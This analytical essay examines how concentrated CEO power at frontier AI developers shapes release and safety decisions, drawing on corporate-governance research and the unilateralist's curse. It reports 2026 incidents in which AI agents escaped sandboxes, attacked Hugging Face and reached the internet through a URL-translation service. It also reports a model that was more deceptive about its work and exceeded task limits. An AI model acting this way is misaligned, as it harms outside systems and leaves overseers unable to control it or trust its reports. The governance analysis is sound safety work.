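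Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus. The trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters if the trustees must judge a technical dispute between the CEO and a worried researcher. Bernanke's experience of the 2008 financial crisis may still be useful when experts disagree and the losses could fall on everyone.

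*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To remove Dario Amodei, they would have to either persuade their chosen directors to dismiss him or replace those directors with others who would. No founder would have to consent. Among the four founder-led developers, only OpenAI has a comparable way to remove its chief executive, and Altman sits on the body that controls that process.

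But the trust can lose its majority in practice if it leaves a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board that, in early October, before the listing, had seven seats, four of which the trust could fill. One of those four had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

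If the three trust-appointed directors had opposed a plan and the other three had supported it, the CEO's vote would have broken the tie, and the plan would have passed. With the vacancy filled, the trust's directors could have defeated the plan by four votes to three. The tie-breaking rule didn't apply where the CEO had a conflict of interest, so Amodei presumably couldn't have used it to save his own job. The prospectus still gives the trust a majority of authorised seats, which include empty ones, so a vacancy could have a similar effect after the listing.

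Others can also overrule the trust. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end it, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule it if the employees agree. That would give Anthropic's employees a formal way to do something similar to what OpenAI's employees did in 2023, when they overturned a board decision by threatening to leave. The founders and employees might well use this power if the trust's directors dismissed a popular CEO.

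The trust still has some power. It can appoint several sceptical directors, who can ask questions and see documents long before anyone wants to dismiss the CEO. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But the trust has never publicly opposed the founders on a major decision, so it is hard to know how much power it has when it disagrees with them.

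### Who decides whether to release a model

Dismissing a CEO can't undo a dangerous release, so the developers' safety frameworks, which specify who must approve a model beforehand, matter more here. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their frameworks in 2026, and the 2025 versions described here may assign decisions differently from the current ones.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and advised whether the safeguards were good enough. The CEO, or someone the CEO chose, then made the decision and could accept any remaining risk. That decision stood unless the board reversed it, and the board's safety and security committee could demand information.

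How much protection this gives depends on how many of the CEO's decisions they review. In the earlier example of two managers who judge projects independently, if a committee reviewed a fifth of the CEO's decisions, the company would go ahead with about 26% of bad projects, compared with 9% if the committee had to approve every decision. But the company would also go ahead with 77% of good projects instead of 64%.

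Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to two people, the CEO and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to tell the board and the trust what they had decided before going ahead, but didn't need approval from either. The board did have to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. If the CEO can replace an officer who refuses to go ahead, the CEO effectively makes the decision alone.

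Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, became the officer in 2024. He has far more standing than most of the bank risk officers in Ellul and Yerramilli's study, because he is a senior scientist and has a say in how the founders vote. But he is less independent than an outsider would be. At the November listing's valuation, a founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so he has a lot to lose if a delay lets a competitor get ahead.

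Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 required an internal governance body to approve the safety case for a model that reached certain danger levels, but didn't name the person who would have the final say. Meta's framework of February 2025 left release decisions to a leadership team. These arrangements may work well while everyone agrees, but Meta's team answers to a CEO who controls the shareholder vote, as does anyone at xAI who objects to a release. Written rules at the two companies can slow the CEO and create a record of objections, but they can't stop a CEO who is willing to change them.

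## What the corporate evidence implies for frontier AI developers

A CEO who can change the safety rules won't necessarily change them for the worse. The case for worrying anyway combines the corporate findings with some assumptions about AI, roughly as follows:

1. Companies have more extreme results when nobody can easily overrule the CEO, at least partly because nobody can.
2. Several frontier AI developers have such CEOs.
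3. Power affects decisions about dangerous AI models in the same way as it affects share returns and profits.
4. More extreme decisions make serious harm to the public more likely, even if the average decision is no worse.

If all four claims are true, concentrated power at AI developers puts the public at greater risk. The inference from share returns to decisions about dangerous models is the hardest to support, because the corporate studies include almost no decisions of that kind.

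### How far the findings carry over

The evidence that CEO power makes company results more extreme is strongest for founders, and four of the five leading US developers have a founder as CEO. But Adams and colleagues say their study doesn't show that every form of CEO power has this effect. Musk and Zuckerberg get much of their power from the shareholder votes they control, which the study's three measures of power leave out. Those votes protect a CEO from dismissal, and managers protected by anti-takeover laws became more cautious.

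The developers also differ in how powerful their CEOs are, and the worry applies most clearly to SpaceX and Meta, whose founders control most of the votes.

Most of the studies cover large listed companies. That limitation matters less than it did a year ago, because SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026 and OpenAI is now the only one of the five that isn't listed. A bigger problem is that the findings are averages over many companies and are a weak guide to any one of them. Adams and colleagues found that the monthly gap between actual and expected returns was 18.5% larger under founders. If these gaps follow a bell curve and two companies are otherwise alike, the founder's company will have the larger gap in about 55% of months, compared with 50% by chance.

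The outcomes studied are also mostly financial, and a CEO who takes risks with shareholders' money may be careful with other people's lives, or the reverse. The few studies of physical harm have conflicting results. Workplaces had fewer injuries under CEOs with structural power and more under those with ownership power, the kind founders usually have.

### How AI differs from other industries

Executive power affected results mainly in industries where executives had real choices, and AI developers seem to give their executives many. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for safety reasons. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had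 got into outsiders' computer systems during tests. Both decisions may have been right, since the companies' models and safeguards differed, but no regulator or market forced them to make the same choice.

Competition could still leave CEOs less discretion than this suggests. If any developer that waits six months loses its customers and best researchers, every CEO will release models at about the same time, and it won't matter much who makes the decision. Restraining individual CEOs would then do little to reduce the danger, because it would come from rivalry.

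CEOs also learn little from experience when disasters are rare. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 99%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the CEO still has little idea which of these risks the company is running. Smaller failures have been common. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted without permission online. These incidents provide useful feedback about security, but people can draw opposite lessons from them because the damage was limited, and a confident CEO may conclude that the company can cope.

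People outside the company would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe, which weakens the case for simply sharing power more widely among executives. As in the earlier example of a project that mostly harmed outsiders, well-informed colleagues may approve a plan because it is good for the company.

A powerful founder can also be a safeguard. A pause costs money immediately, while its benefit may be a disaster that never happens, which nobody can point to. A hired CEO might find a pause hard to defend to impatient shareholders, whereas a founder with most of the votes can ignore them. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, requiring a CEO to get agreement before proceeding should reduce risk, but requiring it before stopping should increase risk.

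### Why the least careful developer matters

An investor who owns shares in all five developers can offset one company's losses with another's gains. But if a single developer's mistake is enough to cause a disaster, another developer's success can't offset the harm to the public, so the worst decision matters more than the average one.

Suppose that each developer's level of care follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation σ, and that the five are independent. Then:

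expected care of the least careful of five = mean − 1.16 × σ

With two developers, the least careful is expected to be 0.56σ below the mean, and with ten, 1.54σ below. Doubling the spread doubles these distances, so the least careful of five would be expected to be 2.33 of the original standard deviations below the mean. Average care would have to rise by 1.16 original standard deviations to bring that developer back to where it was. So even if founders run better companies on average, that may not make up for a wider spread.

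The corporate evidence doesn't suggest that powerful CEOs double the spread, though. For founders, the best estimate for monthly returns is the 18.5% increase above. The table shows how different increases would change the chance of a disaster, if one happens whenever any of the five falls at least a given number of original standard deviations below the mean.

| How far below the mean causes a disaster | Original spread | Spread 18.5% larger | Spread doubled |
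|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 11% | 21% | 58% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.7% | 2.8% | 29% |

Even the smaller increase nearly doubles the chance of a disaster in the first row and quadruples it in the second. The exact numbers mean little, because nobody knows whether care follows a bell curve, and the estimated chance of an extreme case depends heavily on that assumption. The 18.5% could also be too low for this purpose, because much of the movement in share returns has nothing to do with the CEO, so founders' decisions may differ from each other by more than that. It could be too high if safety decisions hardly depend on who is CEO.

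Harm also doesn't always depend on the least careful developer. One company's AI agent can attack a hospital however careful the other four companies are, but their models might be good enough to block the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Where defence works, the most capable and careful developer matters too, and a wider spread among developers improves the best as much as it worsens the worst. The calculation therefore applies best to harm that is fast, hard to block and impossible to undo.

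### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) describe a closely related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. It arises when several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because only one person needs to overestimate its value. Examples in Effective Altruism Concepts include leaking information about weapons, one country deciding alone to alter the climate, and introducing rabbits to Australia.

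Neither the curse nor the averaging argument about CEOs assumes greed or recklessness. The two problems also make each other worse. For example, a harmful release might have a true value of −10, and each person judging it might make an error with a standard deviation of 10. A developer goes ahead if its final estimate is above zero. Errors are independent across developers, but colleagues at the same developer may think alike.

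| Who decides at each developer | Chance that one developer goes ahead | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| CEO alone | 16% | 58% |
| Five equals, errors correlated at 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| Five equals, independent errors | 1.3% | 6% |

Sharing decisions inside each company greatly reduces the curse if colleagues really think independently, but much less if they don't.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, propose a norm against acting alone in such situations. Under this norm, a developer that is the only one willing to release something would treat the others' reluctance as evidence against its own estimate. Careful bidders in an auction make a similar adjustment because the winner has probably overestimated the item's value.

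Conformity also stops good releases. If the release in the example had a true value of +10, a single CEO would approve it 84% of the time, and at least one of five CEOs almost always would. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people worry too much about unilateral action, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back if the release turns out to be a mistake.

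### Shared beliefs and rivalry

The leaders of AI developers aren't independent of each other. They read the same research and hire from the same companies, and all seven founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. If their levels of care correlate at 0.5, the least careful of five is expected to be only 0.82 standard deviations below the mean, and with a correlation of 1 the expected gap is zero.

But shared beliefs also make it more likely that all developers fail at once. The chance that all five fall at least two standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 160 million if they are independent, and 1 in 44 if they move together perfectly. When all five fall that far together, no careful developer remains to help limit the damage. Shared beliefs make isolated accidents less common, but restraining one CEO does little about failures that involve every developer.

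Rivalry can spread carelessness even among developers that disagree. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News. If every developer moved halfway towards the least careful one, average care would fall by 0.58σ. A wider spread in care would then lower the average as well as the minimum, even if powerful CEOs were initially no less careful than others.

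Developers can also influence each other toward caution. Axios reports that all the frontier AI companies have signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios also calls "pacing" a more anodyne term than pausing, and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A letter like this may help most by giving a cautious CEO something to show impatient investors.

### Restraint in 2026

Several decisions that AI companies made in 2026 don't seem to put speed before safety. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, so in April the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If Anthropic was still dividing responsibilities as its 2025 policy set out, Amodei and Kaplan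 would have made the April decision together.

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring alone took about 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitored.

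The improvements didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that translates web addresses. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the problem, and in early October resumed training without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

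During that second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, of whether it stayed within the limits of its task and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson 2026) gives OpenAI credit for cancelling the release despite these drawbacks.

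It is less clear who made these decisions, because none of the public explanations identifies who had the final word. Jain explained the cancellation. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on the first pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Micah Carroll, who leads preparations for self-improving AI, announced the second on social media. Altman accepted responsibility in general terms in a 2025 interview, saying that he and the board ultimately decide how OpenAI's models should behave and that "the person you should hold accountable is me" (Fortune, 2025).

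If Altman ordered the pause despite objections from investors and colleagues, it shows what a strong CEO can do for safety, but if he gave way to staff, it supports the opposite conclusion, that safety can benefit when a CEO has to listen. There is some evidence of pressure from staff. Several senior safety leaders had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

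These decisions are consistent with the worry about variability, because a CEO who decides alone should sometimes be unusually cautious as well as unusually reckless, but they don't confirm it. In about three months, OpenAI had two serious security failures and made several costly safety decisions, which is a wide range of results for one company. But it attributed the September escape to a gap in its network controls, which could happen under any CEO.

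The examples are also a biased sample, because companies announce their restraint but rarely disclose that someone argued for a delay and lost. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it left the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the market. Jackson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models had. All of these decisions come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose CEOs have less formal protection than Musk or Zuckerberg, so they are weak evidence about Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies, where the worry is greatest.

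### Risk officers who can stop the work

Banks with senior, well-paid risk officers did better in the financial crisis, but forcing banks to create such posts didn't clearly make them safer. For an AI developer, the title of the person responsible for safety therefore matters less than whether work stops when that person objects.

OpenAI introduced a limited power of this kind in August. When its monitoring system detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is useful because staff don't have to persuade a more powerful colleague before stopping the work. But the rule covers only what the monitoring system detects, and it doesn't give those teams a veto over whether to start a large training run.

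OpenAI proposed something similar for larger decisions in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Writing one forces people to state their assumptions, which makes mistakes easier for others to find. But a safety case restrains the CEO only as much as the CEO wants if the CEO both appoints its writers and decides whether it is good enough.

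### Board vetoes

The corporate evidence for vetoes is somewhat better. Overconfident CEOs invested less after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms made boards more independent, and strong boards seem to have blocked mainly bad acquisitions. OpenAI's safety and security committee can already veto major releases, according to OpenAI (2025).

A board veto over releases would have come too late for the incidents of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests, as was the one that reached the chatbot in September. To prevent that kind of harm, a board would need a say in large training runs and the internal use of new models. It can't approve thousands of experiments one by one, but it could approve the few largest runs and the security standards for the rest.

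Directors would also need someone other than the CEO to tell them what could go wrong. Directors in the corporate studies were judging acquisitions and factories, which experienced business people understand. A director who can recognise an overpriced acquisition may not be able to tell whether a model's test results are alarming.

A veto is worth little if the CEO can replace the directors who use it. Adams and Ferreira point out that a company can't undo a dual-class share structure without the controlling shareholder's consent. At Meta and SpaceX, an effective veto would therefore have to come from the law or from the founder's decision to give up power.

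### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside assessors work inside the company, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The averaging argument is a good reason to do this. If five colleagues make estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.5, the average of their estimates has an error with a standard deviation of 7.7. Adding a sixth colleague whose errors follow the same pattern reduces this only to 7.6. Adding an equally accurate outsider whose errors are independent can reduce it to 6.1, lower than any number of additional insiders could achieve, if the company gives the outsider's estimate about 38% of the weight.

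Outsiders can also notice problems that a company hasn't reported. According to Kahn, the research firm Transluce said in September that it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend as the chatbot incident. An assessor inside the company could check a suspicion like that against internal records.

Assessors inside a company have no vote, so a CEO can ignore their opinion. But they can make a danger harder to ignore by telling directors, trustees, employees and the public about it. Similarly, some banks did better when the risk officer reported to the board instead of the CEO, though this is only an analogy, and the corporate studies don't test embedded assessors directly. The companies also invited the assessors and could presumably end the arrangement, so an assessor that hopes to keep its access may soften its criticism.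 And if METR misses a danger at Anthropic, it may well miss the same one at OpenAI.

These arrangements also cover only two of the five developers. In the earlier example with doubled spread, the chance that at least one developer falls two original standard deviations below the mean is 58%. If assessors returned two companies to the original spread, the chance would fall to 43%. Restraining all five would reduce it to 11%. Jackson therefore argues that governments, not companies, should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In August, the US government's review process was still voluntary. A compulsory process would include the developers least willing to be reviewed, but reviewers who overlooked a danger might overlook it at all five.
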